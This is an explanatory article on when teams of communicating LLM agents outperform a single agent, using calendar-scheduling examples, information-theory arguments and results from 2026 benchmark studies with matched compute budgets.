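# When LLM agents negotiate and share information: how they behave, and when it beats one agent working alone

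## What is being compared when AI agents talk to each other?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result, and choosing again until the task ends. People now use agents to repair software, search the web and book appointments. These agents increasingly encounter other agents they can write to, sometimes because a developer split a large task among several, and sometimes because several people each sent their own agent to the same calendar or codebase. Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments on what agents write to each other and whether it helps. The results seem contradictory without knowing what each team of communicating agents was compared with.

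### What an agent can see

An agent's knowledge of its current task is in its context: the instructions, the user's request, the files it has opened, the results of its earlier actions, and any messages it has received. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines context as the set of tokens (word fragments) the model has available when it writes its next output. As the context grows, the model recalls any one item in it less accurately, so even a useful message makes the receiving agent less accurate at recalling everything else.

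A tool is software that the agent can call, such as a search engine, a calculator or a calendar. The agent writes the call, and the surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the context as text. Messages from other agents are also added as text, so a calendar program's list of Ben's free hours and a note from Ben's agent with the same list are almost the same input to the receiving model. But the calendar program copies a record, while Ben's agent decides what to write and may have left something out, written too late or made a mistake.

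A message does not change the model itself. Older knowledge-based programs had a "tell" operation that added a fact to a permanent store. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that an LLM has no such operation, so a fact in the prompt holds only for that session. Two agents running on the same model therefore share what it learned in training, but they need messages or a record both can open to share anything either has read since.

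One agent can also use another as a tool. In a design that Anthropic suggests for complex research, a lead agent gives a helper a question, and the helper works through tens of thousands of tokens and returns a summary of one or two thousand. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents handle this well because the inputs and outputs are well defined, but they have trouble when they must treat each other as lasting peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

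### Telling and bargaining

Agents share information when they report facts, such as that the file is corrupt, the clinic is full, or Ben is free at 10. In other messages, they propose a deal and ask for an answer. Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, in *Automated Negotiation*, a keynote paper from long before LLM agents, distinguish "simple information interchanges" from negotiation, in which agents "come to a mutually acceptable agreement on some matter". To negotiate, an agent must at least be able to make a proposal and answer one.

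Jennings and colleagues describe negotiation as a search through a space of possible agreements, some of which each agent would accept. The agents make offers until one is acceptable to all of them or the rules end the search. If the other agents can only answer yes or no, the proposer is more or less guessing. A reply such as "the price is fine but the delivery is too late" narrows the search. A counter-offer does too, but the proposer has to infer the reasons for it.

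Agents thus share information when they negotiate, and the two activities are not always easy to separate. Jennings and colleagues use "negotiation" even for agents with a common aim. A narrower sense, in which the agents' aims partly differ, is more useful for interpreting experiments, because such agents can gain by distorting the facts they report.

For years such messages had fixed formats. Two standards, KQML from the early 1990s and its more formal successor FIPA-ACL, gave every message a label stating its purpose, such as "request" or "inform". Bădică and colleagues describe a buyer's agent that wants a price from a shop's agent. Under FIPA-ACL it sends a structured record with the label "request". An LLM agent writes "Find out how much item 66A costs!" and relies on the recipient to recognize this as a request. With free text, developers don't have to agree on a vocabulary beforehand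 and agents can ask about things nobody foresaw, but the meaning of a message is no longer certain.

### One meeting, six arrangements

Experiments differ mostly in which arrangements of agents they compare. Several of the usual names for these arrangements come from *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), which gave several people's competing requests to a coordinator, a silent team and a peer-to-peer team. The differences between the arrangements can be counted in a small example.

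Ana is free at 9, 10 and 11, Ben at 10, 11 and 14, and Chloe at 9, 11 and 14. They need an hour when all three are free, and only 11 works. Any two of them share two free hours, so no pair can tell which one to choose without hearing from the third person.

| Arrangement | How it works | Chance of arriving at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone agent | One agent without messages from others; it knows only Ana's calendar and proposes one of Ana's hours at random | 1 in 3 |
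| Tool-augmented agent | One agent that can also call software, in this case a program that reads all three calendars | Certain |
| Coordinator | One agent that receives all three people's requests and acts for all of them | Certain |
| Silent team | One agent per person with no channel between them; each picks a free hour at random | 1 in 27 |
| Peer-to-peer team | One agent per person, able to message each other, none in charge; each sends its free hours once | Certain |
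| Independent attempts | Three standalone agents each propose one of Ana's hours at random; a check keeps a proposal that suits everyone | 19 in 27 |

Each member of the silent team picks 11 one time in three. The team succeeds only if all three pick it, and the chance of that is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, or about 4%. Three independent attempts with the same odds succeed if at least one is right, and the chance of that is 1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27, or about 70%.

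How much talking helps depends on what the team is compared with. Talking helps a great deal compared with staying silent. It raises the chance of success from 70% to 100% compared with making three independent guesses, which is a much smaller but still useful gain. It adds nothing compared with using the coordinator or the calendar tool, because one agent could have looked up what the team sent three messages to learn.

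No single comparison is the correct one, because each answers a different question. Comparing a peer-to-peer team with a silent team measures how much communication helps once the work has been divided. Comparing it with a coordinator measures how much is lost by dividing the work at all. Comparing it with a tool-augmented agent shows whether the facts had to come from another agent. Comparing it with independent attempts tests whether communicating is better than trying more often; researchers write best@k for the best result of *k* agents working apart and team@k for the result of *k* agents that communicate. Keeping the best attempt also requires a verifier, a test or scorer that can tell objectively which result is better. In Ana's case, the verifier would have to know all three calendars, which is enough information to find the answer directly.

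"Silent" means only that the agents on a team cannot send each other messages. In a clinic setting that Paliskara and colleagues built, agents on a silent team could still read shared patient notes, so information passed between them.

The figure of 1 in 27 also depends on the three agents choosing independently, and copies of one model often don't. In one run at Anthropic, 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Suppose the three calendar agents share a habit too. If each takes its earliest free hour, they choose 9, 10 and 9, and if each takes its latest, they choose 11, 14 and 14, so they never meet in either case. If each takes the hour closest to noon, all three choose 11 every time. Results from silent copies of one model may therefore be a poor guide to how three different models would do.

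The certainty of the peer-to-peer team is also an idealisation, because it assumes that every agent sends its whole list, reads the other two and compares them correctly. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents private calendars and asked for a 20-minute slot that suited all of them. With free text, the agents found one in between 1% and 22.5% of 200 cases, depending on the model. Success rose to between 42% and 63.5% when each agent kept a structured record of availability and rejected slots, and the conversation was divided into a rough search, then proposals, then a vote. The rules forbade agents to disclose a complete calendar, which ruled out the easy one-round solution, and the models were mostly small, cheap ones. Still, a good part of the gain came from restoring some of the older rules about which message belongs where.

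### Equal budgets

Three agents normally use more computation than one. If the team does better, the extra computation might be the whole reason, since a single agent would also improve with more time to reason or more attempts. A comparison has a matched budget when the single agent and the team can use the same amount of computation.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares one agent with a team using the same number of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning, and finds that the single agent generally does at least as well. Chu and colleagues count only the tokens in messages between agents, not each agent's private reasoning. That suits a study of communication, but it would be a strange way to compare a team with a single agent, which sends no messages and so would count as using no tokens. Paliskara and colleagues did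 not match token budgets. One pass of their published scenarios with Claude Opus 5 took about 3.4 billion tokens for the peer-to-peer teams, while a run of all the formations together took about 5.4 billion.

A comparison can be very misleading when the two sides use different numbers of tokens or search different amounts of code. When Anthropic had 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview hunt for software flaws together, they found 266, while agents working separately found 21. But the agents working together used 27 million tokens, compared with 6.5 million, and searched more of the code. Within the directories assigned to the separate agents, the two methods used roughly the same number of tokens per flaw. Even when token use is equal, agents working in parallel may finish sooner than one agent working alone, and each starts with less in its context than a single agent that has to hold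 everything.

### When the hours have a price

Now let Ana, Ben and Chloe also be free at 16. One round of sharing free hours no longer settles the matter, because two candidates survive it. The hours also differ in what they cost:

| Hour | Cost to Ana | Cost to Ben | Cost to Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 16 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The best achievable outcome is the best result open to someone who knew every fact and could decide for everyone. If the aim is the lowest total cost, that means meeting at 16, for a total of 3. Meeting at 11 costs 1 more, but would count as a full success if the measure were only whether the meeting took place. Experimenters who design the task themselves can usually compute the optimum exactly. Paliskara and colleagues report many of their scores as a percentage of it. In *CalBench*, a test in which LLM agents book meetings from private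 calendars, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) report how far the actual cost exceeds the optimum.

This measure helps avoid concluding that a team did well just because it did much better than a team whose agents didn't communicate. It also involves an implicit judgement about fairness, because adding Ana's cost of 3 to Ben's cost of 4 assumes that a unit of cost matters equally for both. Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein state this judgement openly in *A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System*, a 1994 design for office calendars. They prefer a schedule worth 0 to one person and 11 to another over one worth 5 to each.

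To find 16, someone has to learn each person's costs, which a list of free hours does not contain. Suppose the group picks the hour with the lowest total *reported* cost. If everyone is truthful, the meeting is at 16 and Ana bears a cost of 3. If Ana instead reports 5, or any other figure above the total cost of 4 for 11, the meeting moves to 11, where her cost is 0 and Ben's is 4. Ben can exaggerate his costs in return, and after a few rounds the reports are of little use. A coordinator does not prevent this if it learns the costs from the same people.

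Ephrati and colleagues studied the same temptation to misreport preferences. In their example, one user values the morning at 7, midday at 4 and the evening at 0, but reports 7, 0 and 0, which moves the meeting from midday to the morning. Their remedy is the Clarke tax, a charge equal to the net loss that a person's report causes the others by changing the result. Ana's report of 5 would make Ben lose 4, so Ana would owe 4, which is more than the 3 Ana would lose by reporting honestly. Ben's truthful report moves the meeting from 11 to 16, which makes Ana lose 3. Ben therefore owes 3, which is less than the 4 Ben would lose by meeting at 11. The scheme needs an authority that hands out points, collects the tax and stops people from trading points on the side. Ephrati and colleagues therefore limited it to closed systems such as a single business. Agents that meet on the open internet have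 no such authority over them by default.

In Zou and colleagues' test, five agents keep private calendars of 16 slots and receive meetings one after another, each for three of them. In half of the tasks, moving an errand carries a penalty of 1 to 3, depending on the errand. In those tasks, a simple program without a language model booked every meeting, with an average penalty 0.32 above the optimum. Participants in that program send the organiser their full list of penalties. The LLM agents booked between 77% and 84% of the meetings. The comparison is a little unfair to them because their instructions forbade them to share their penalties and let them describe difficulty only in general words.

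Zou and colleagues assumed truthful reporting, so no agent in their test tries Ana's trick. Leaving costs out still seems to have hurt the results. GPT-5.4 Mini offered time slots about as often as the other models did, but it mentioned its own costs or constraints at a rate of 6.3%, compared with 29.2% for the others. Its average excess cost was 1.49, and no other model's was above 0.59.

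## What can messages add in principle?

In the calendar example, the coordinator did at least as well as the team because it already had every fact the team's messages could contain. The same can be proved for any task in which one agent could have all the facts. But the proof assumes conditions that real agents often don't meet, and messages can help a great deal when one of those conditions fails.

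### One bit about eight states

Suppose exactly one of eight equally likely states is true. A sender knows which one and can send a receiver a single bit, 0 or 1. Without the message, the receiver has a 1/8 chance of guessing the true state. With it, the receiver can make one guess for 0 and another for 1, so it can be right about at most two of the eight states. Its chance is therefore at most 1/4, whatever code the two agents agree on. A second bit can raise the chance to 1/2, and a third can make success certain.

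If the receiver only needs to know whether the number is odd, one bit is enough. The sender writes 1 for odd and 0 for even, and the receiver's chance of being right goes from 1/2 to 1. If the sender instead uses the bit to say whether the number is above 4, the message is just as short and true, but the receiver's chance stays at 1/2 because half the numbers in each group are odd.

### The data processing inequality

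Call the facts X, the message M and the right answer Y. The sender computes M from X, and the receiver decides from M alone. The mutual information I(Y; M) is the average number of bits by which knowing M reduces uncertainty about Y. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, rules out any gain from processing:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X)

The theorem also applies to the receiver's decision, which cannot carry more information about X than M does because the receiver computes it from M. In the example, X holds three bits and M at most one, so the decision holds at most one bit about the true state.

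The same conclusion follows without information theory. If a team has a rule for getting from M to an answer, an agent that holds X can write M itself and apply the same rule, which gives it exactly the team's error rate. It may also find a better rule. Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela use this argument in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* to explain why an agent that reads everything should do at least as well as a team that passes summaries.

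The argument holds only if the single agent has all the facts and uses them as well in a long context as in a short one. The messages must bring in no evidence from outside X. The budgets must also be equal, because the inequality measures information, not the work of extracting it. For example, a Sudoku puzzle determines its solution, so a message containing the solution adds no information, but it saves the receiver a lot of work.

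### A test on multi-hop questions

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on multi-hop questions, which can only be answered by chaining several facts. They took them from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and used Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The single agent got the whole allowance of thinking tokens for one pass. Each of five team designs had to divide the same allowance among its members. In one, a chain of workers took the steps of the question in order; in another, two agents answered separately and then criticised each other. These are the average accuracies across the four models and both collections:

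| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Chain of workers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams' lead at 100 tokens probably means little. *PACE* (2026), a synthesis of comparisons between teams and single agents, attributes it to reasoning that stopped too early. At every larger token budget, Tran and Kiela found the single agent best or statistically tied with the best. But its average lead over debate was under one point at 5,000 tokens and above. Such a small lead is consistent with the theorem, which implies only that the single agent does no worse.

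Although both were allowed 1,000 tokens, the chain of Gemini 2.5 Flash workers wrote about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent. The single agent did better overall on MuSiQue, answering 124 questions that the chain missed, often because the chain had drifted away from the question. But the chain answered 72 that the single agent missed, and in those cases it had considered about twice as many people, places and other entities.

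### Facts that nobody can put in one place

Sometimes no agent can hold all of X, because the facts are private or belong to different organisations. Messages can then add as much as the missing facts are worth, if they contain the right information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another knows which type arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%. The agents can find out whether the connectors match by exchanging the types, but not by exchanging their estimates.

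In a larger version of the test, orders and products also had a capacity and a temperature rating. Combining the agents' probability estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60. But when three agents each had an independent sensor reading from the same machine, correctly combining their probability estimates worked exactly as well as sharing the readings.

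A sender may also not know what the receiver needs. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent held a table of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries and the other knew which entry mattered. They had 64 tokens for messages. When the first agent sent table rows without knowing which entry mattered, 74 out of 100 answers were correct. When the other agent first sent the number of the entry, all 100 were correct. Asking first helped here because it saved space. A denser code that fitted the whole table into the same 64 tokens did equally well without the question on the 50 cases where Chu and Shen tried it.

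### Contexts too long to use well

The argument also fails if the single agent has all the facts in its context but uses them badly. The inequality then compares the team's messages with all of X, rather than with the part of X that the agent uses. Tran and Kiela simulated this by damaging the text before Qwen3-30B-A3B read it. With 30% of the tokens replaced by random ones, the single agent stayed ahead of the chain of workers, but at 70% the chain was clearly better. When they instead deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences, the single agent kept a small lead even at the heaviest setting.

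*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) studies the clutter that builds up during real work, which is not much like random damage. In their model, each agent in a relay avoids some errors by starting with a short context, but every handover adds a few. The relay beats a single agent once the errors it avoids outweigh those the handovers add. If accuracy does not fall as the context gets longer, the relay never does better.

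In one test, gpt-oss-20b kept a running balance through ledgers of 20, 50 or 100 transactions, with each transaction about 400 tokens long. Some transactions reversed an earlier one and gave only its ID, so the agent had to look back for the amount. A single agent got 2.7% of transactions wrong while its context was under 2,000 tokens, and 71% once it was above 36,000. In a relay, a new agent took over after every five transactions with a short note from the last one. The relay reached the right final balance in 64% of the 20-transaction ledgers, compared with 49% for the single agent. At 50 transactions the figures were 18% and 4%, and at 100 they were 10% and 0%.

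Anchan and Sen calculated from the error rates and handover losses that the relay should do better on ledgers of about ten or more transactions. They tested no ledger shorter than 20 transactions, so that threshold is untested. They also settled the details of the calculation only after all the runs were complete. The relay generated twice as many tokens on the shortest ledgers, mostly in notes, but about the same number on the longest.

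This does not clearly count in favour of teams. The fresh context is what helped, and a single agent could get it by writing itself the same note every five transactions and clearing its context. Anchan and Sen describe this as decomposition without a second agent.

### Work done in parallel

The inequality leaves out the time that agents can save by working in parallel. Whether dividing the work helps depends on the task. *PACE* cites gains on financial research that divides into parallel parts and losses on software and planning tasks whose steps depend on each other.

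Parallel attempts can also be a better use of a fixed budget than longer thinking. In a case that Anchan and Sen work out, one attempt fails about 16% of the time, and more thinking cannot bring this below 8%. A majority vote among many attempts removes the failures that occur independently, but not those that all the attempts share. With enough attempts, voting therefore fails less often than longer thinking if less than about half of the failures are shared. Copies of one model may share more than that, and any gain comes from making independent attempts, not from exchanging messages.

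### Evidence gained by acting

Agents can also find facts that were not in X. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) divides a planner's risk of failure into two parts: the risk that is unavoidable given the information it has, and the risk that comes from using that information badly. A reviewer that rereads the same reports can reduce only the second part, but one that opens another record can also reduce the first.

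Suppose the bit in the one-bit example has cut the eight states to four. The receiver cannot raise its chance of picking the right state above 1/4 by thinking more. If it can check one state against the original record, its chance rises to 1/2, and with three checks it is certain to find the right one. Ao and colleagues give a general upper limit of (*q* + 1)/*h* on the chance of success, where *h* is the number of equally likely candidates left and *q* is the number of such checks.

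Being able to check later also changes which messages are worth sending. Ao and colleagues describe a service centre that can handle eleven of its twelve appointments and needs an outside provider for the other. A specialist that can send only a yes or no could report whether one particular provider is free for that appointment, or whether any provider is. A yes to the narrow question completes the plan, while a yes to the broad one is more likely but requires the coordinator to open a record to find out who is free. In some cases, the most efficient arrangement has identical specialists answer different questions. In one worked example, two report whether any provider is free and the rest report on a named provider.

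If only the team can access new evidence, comparing it with a single agent mostly measures the effect of that access. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports the clearest gains from tools on questions where each step needed a web source and on tasks with files that the model could not read directly. A single agent with tools could do both, so acting separately gives a team an advantage only if its members can reach different evidence or reach it sooner.

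### What a short message leaves out

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, ask the reverse question, whether a team can do everything a single agent can. It can if messages have no length limit, because the first agent can work for a while and then send its entire context to the second, which carries on as the first would have done. So if a team and a single agent follow the same plan, any difference between them must come from what the messages leave out.

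Leaving things out can help or hurt. Yu and colleagues describe this with the information bottleneck, a standard way of trading the size of a summary against its usefulness. Let X now be everything in the sending agent's context, M the message, and Y what the next agent has to work out. The gain from sending M instead of all of X is

gain = H(X | M) − β × [I(X; Y) − I(M; Y)]

H(X | M) is the amount of context that the message leaves out. It counts as a benefit because the next agent has less clutter to read. The term in brackets is the useful information lost. Its weight, β, is larger for stronger models, which cope better with clutter and so have more to lose from a summary. If X is the three-bit state and M is the odd-or-even bit, the message leaves out two bits. An agent that only needs to know whether the state is odd or even loses nothing useful, so the gain is 2. An agent that must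 name the state loses two useful bits, so the gain is 2 − 2β, which is negative if β is above 1.

This theory is fairly loose. The formula treats every omitted bit as equally helpful, whether or not it would have confused anyone. Yu and colleagues also did not measure β or the information lost. They judged from each task's structure how much a sufficient message would have to contain, so their experiments can test the direction of the effect but not its size.

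In 18 comparisons, a team and a single agent had the same maximum number of steps. The table shows the team's lead, in percentage points, over the single agent, which followed the same sequence of subtasks with its full context in view.

| Task | What the message must carry | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Where an object is and its state | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
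| WideSearch (web research) | Almost nothing | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| TravelPlanner, common-sense checks | Little | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | Product details and search history | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| TravelPlanner, hard constraints | Facts from the whole itinerary | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |
| WorkBench (office software) | Exact IDs, times and results | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

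The team led in all nine comparisons where a short message was enough. When the next agent needed many details, the strongest model did worse as a team every time. This is roughly what the theory predicts, but the single-agent baseline had to follow an imposed plan, which makes the team look better by comparison. On ALFWorld, an ordinary Qwen3.5-27B agent without an imposed plan succeeded 90.3% of the time, slightly more often than the team at 89.5%. With the two weaker models, the team also beat the ordinary agent.

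Yu and colleagues also removed needed facts from the messages and changed nothing else. On WebShop, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 30.3% to 22.5% when the message kept only the product's name. On ALFWorld, removing the object's location and state lowered the success rate by 1.5 to 5.2 points. This drop is surprisingly small, perhaps because the next agent could look for the object again.

### A complete message can still fail

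The messages discussed so far failed only because they omitted something. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, show that a message can also fail when it contains everything the decision requires. They call a message Bayes-sufficient if an ideal reasoner could decide as well from it as from the sender's whole context. Real receivers are not ideal reasoners, so they can still decide badly from such a message.

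The eight states can illustrate their proof. The receiver needs to know whether the number is above 4, and it can only compare a number with a cut-off. Given the original number, it is always right. Now let the sender recode 1, 2, 3, 4 as 1, 3, 5, 7 and recode 5, 6, 7, 8 as 2, 4, 6, 8. An ideal reader would see that an even number now means "above 4". But the two answers alternate along the number line, so the receiver's best cut-off still gets three of the eight cases wrong. With more states, the error rate approaches one half, the same as guessing at random. The original context can also contain any amount of irrelevant material, so the useless message may be far shorter than the context that worked perfectly.

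LLM agents are much more flexible than this receiver, but the form of a message still affects how well they do. When Xie and colleagues put the same content into an unfamiliar code, accuracy fell by 13.5 points on τ-bench, a customer-service test, and by 6 points on ContextBench, which tests whether agents find the relevant source code. Accuracy did not change on a test of function calls.

In the main experiments, a sender with a broad view wrote a message of at most 128 tokens to a receiver that had to choose the next file or tool and what to do with it. On ContextBench, a Qwen3.5-9B receiver was right 63.3% of the time alone, 77.5% with a message from a larger Qwen model, and 29.4% when given the sender's full context. On ToolSandbox, where the receiver already did well alone, the message lowered its accuracy from 88.9% to 65.3%.

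A better sender did not always help either. When Xie and colleagues replaced a sender of the receiver's own size with a larger one, accuracy rose by 21 points on ContextBench but fell by 26 on ToolSandbox. Across 41 such swaps, the stronger sender tended to help when the receiver's accuracy without a message was below about 63%, and to hurt above that. τ-bench was an exception. The receiver scored only 13.9% alone, yet the stronger sender made the result slightly worse.

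One experiment on ContextBench gave eight receivers the same stored messages from DeepSeek-V3.1, to separate the receiver's part from the sender's. Six receivers scored between 68% and 73% for choosing both the right file and the right action. GLM-5 chose the right file as often as the best of them but scored 38.2%, and MiniMax-M2.5 scored 3.6%. Both often chose to read the file when only an edit counted as correct. Reading a file before editing it can be reasonable, and a score for a single step cannot show whether the edit would have come next. Still, because the messages were identical, the differences in score must come from the receivers.

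Sometimes the receiver needs only a larger reasoning budget to use a message correctly. Chu and Shen gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete table of 1,024 entries in compact code, along with the number of the entry it needed. It found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when given the same messages and eight times the reasoning budget.

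## Does a team beat one agent with the same tools and budget?

An ideal agent that could read everything would do at least as well as any team. Real agents fall short of this, so a team could still win by using the same facts better. Published experiments often report such wins, but in many of them the team also had more attempts or more tokens than the single agent.

### What counts as the same budget

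Experimenters can match a team and a single agent on tokens, calls to the model, money or time. *PACE* also counts independent attempts and calls to outside tools, and separates thinking tokens from total tokens. No experiment can match all of these at once, because three agents working in parallel use three times as many tokens as one agent working for the same amount of time.

Matching calls can also mislead, because some calls are much longer than others. Suppose five agents answer a question, then read one another's answers and revise, twice. They make 15 calls. But in each of the two later rounds every agent also reads four answers, which makes 40 extra answers to read. If an answer accounts for a fifth of the tokens in one ordinary attempt, that reading costs as much as 8 more attempts. A fair opponent would be one agent with 23 attempts. In general, *K* agents that debate for *T* rounds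 use as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

independent attempts, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt.

Without a verifier, a single agent can still use extra attempts by taking a majority vote. *PACE* uses data from Choi and colleagues, who ran debates among five agents on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a vote among the five agents' first answers, before any of them had read another's, and 71.5% for the full debates. The extra attempts therefore raised accuracy by 7.7 points, and the discussion then reduced it by 3.2.

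A comparison with unequal budgets can still show that a team gained nothing by communicating, if a single agent does as well with a smaller budget. To show that communicating helped, a study must give the single agent at least as large a budget as the team.

### How teams do against repeated attempts

*PACE* applies this reasoning to 516 team configurations from nine published studies.

| The team's opponent | Comparisons | Team's average lead |
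|---|---|---|
| One attempt by a single agent | 358 | −3.2 points |
| Several independent attempts, combined without discussion | 360 | −5.1 points |
| A single agent matched on some resource | 114 | −1.2 points |

In the last two rows together, the team scored an average of 4.2 points lower than the single agent and did no better in 74% of the comparisons. In 123 cases, a team beat a single agent's one attempt, and the same study also tested the single agent with several attempts. With several attempts allowed, the team's lead disappeared in 53 of those cases, though most of the 53 leads had been small enough to be noise.

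These averages depend heavily on a few studies. Half of the comparisons with a single attempt come from Zhang and colleagues, and without them teams trail by only about half a point. Of the 114 matched comparisons, 96 come from Tran and Kiela's experiment on multi-hop questions. In half of those 96, the "team" is one agent revising its own answer, which barely counts as a team. Without that design, Tran and Kiela's teams average 0.2 points ahead, so the two sides are about level at equal thinking tokens.

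Two of the nine studies favour teams. Wunderlich and colleagues report that teams led by an average of 2.0 points with roughly comparable computation, but this average comes from only two comparisons. Ke and colleagues' method beat the baselines they chose by 8.9 points, but trailed by 2.4 points in a later audit by other researchers. Six of the nine studies began as sceptical audits, so the averages are weak evidence of how often teams win across the literature.

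*PACE* also includes a new experiment in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The debates were right 56.7% of the time and used 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 independent attempts was right 58.1% of the time and used 13,982. The difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error, but the team's extra tokens didn't improve its results. When each agent instead received messages about unrelated questions, accuracy was 55.0%, so the content of the messages hardly mattered. The debates did make the agents agree more. All five gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent attempts.

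The single agent's advantage was much larger when each agent in the team had only part of the evidence. A debate among five such agents reached 18.2%, while one agent with all the evidence reached 92.5% in a single attempt of 777 tokens. Debate still did better than voting without discussion, which reached 1.0% with nearly the same number of tokens.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Exam questions may be a poor test of teams, because an agent can answer them without acting. Kim, Gu and colleagues (*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) used tasks that take many steps, such as researching a company or fixing a bug. They kept the prompts and tools the same across 260 configurations, which combined nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six benchmarks and five arrangements of agents. The most capable models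 were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Apart from the single agent, the arrangements were:

- an independent team of three agents that exchanged no messages, with their outputs simply joined together
- a led team, in which a lead agent directed three helpers and checked their work
- a peer-to-peer team of three that debated for three rounds
- a hybrid, with a lead agent and some messages between helpers

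The latest version of the study's preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), gives results for each benchmark. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's success rate, so +80.8% on financial research means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Led team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
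| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench (office software) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The peer-to-peer team did best on web research, at +9.2%, and on office software, at +5.6%. The average change over all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%, but the results depended heavily on the task.

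In PlanCraft, each step changes what the next one can use. A single agent could make a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite into place and crafting the wall. A team with a leader assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Looking up the recipe took no time, and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had substantial work to do. But in the financial tasks, one agent could read the news while another went through regulatory filings and a third looked at operations. A single agent working through the same sources one at a time covered fewer of them.

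Much of the gain on financial research did not come from communication. The independent team gained 57% without exchanging any messages, about 70% of the led team's gain. The biggest help seems to have been that three agents looked in more places than one.

Extra computation may also have helped the teams. Kim and colleagues describe budgets as matched, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but the single agent took 7.2 turns on average, the peer-to-peer team 26.1 and the hybrid 44.3. The single agent and the peer-to-peer team had almost the same success rates, at 46.6% and 47.7%, but the single agent got 2.8 times as many successes per token, so the team must have used nearly three times as many tokens in total. This makes the teams' losses on PlanCraft more convincing, since they lost despite using more computation, but it makes their gains on financial research harder to interpret.

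### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues' best-known result is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks. The rule comes from a regression that predicts success from the model's general capability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's success rate, and measures of coordination such as extra turns and duplicated work. The terms behind the rule are

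log(1 + n) × (0.040 − 0.236 × P)

where *n* is the number of agents and *P* is the single agent's success rate, both on standardised scales. The bracket becomes negative when *P* is above 0.040/0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above average, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%. Above that point, more agents lower the predicted score.

The exact threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the 0.236 were exactly right, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below average to nearly 0.7 above. The 0.236 is also in some doubt, because its p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105 after correcting for the similarity between results from the same benchmark. The single agent's success rate remains a significant predictor in its own right after this correction, but its coefficient is positive, which means only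 that tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for a team.

The rule did pass one test on new data. An earlier version of the preprint put the threshold at about 45% before Kim and colleagues added SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. On those two benchmarks, the rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%). However, each combination had only 20 tasks, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 points. Chance also favours the rule somewhat, because a single agent that scores well by luck looks both more capable and harder for a team to beat. Teams can also do worse than a single agent below the threshold, as the led teams did on Terminal-Bench.

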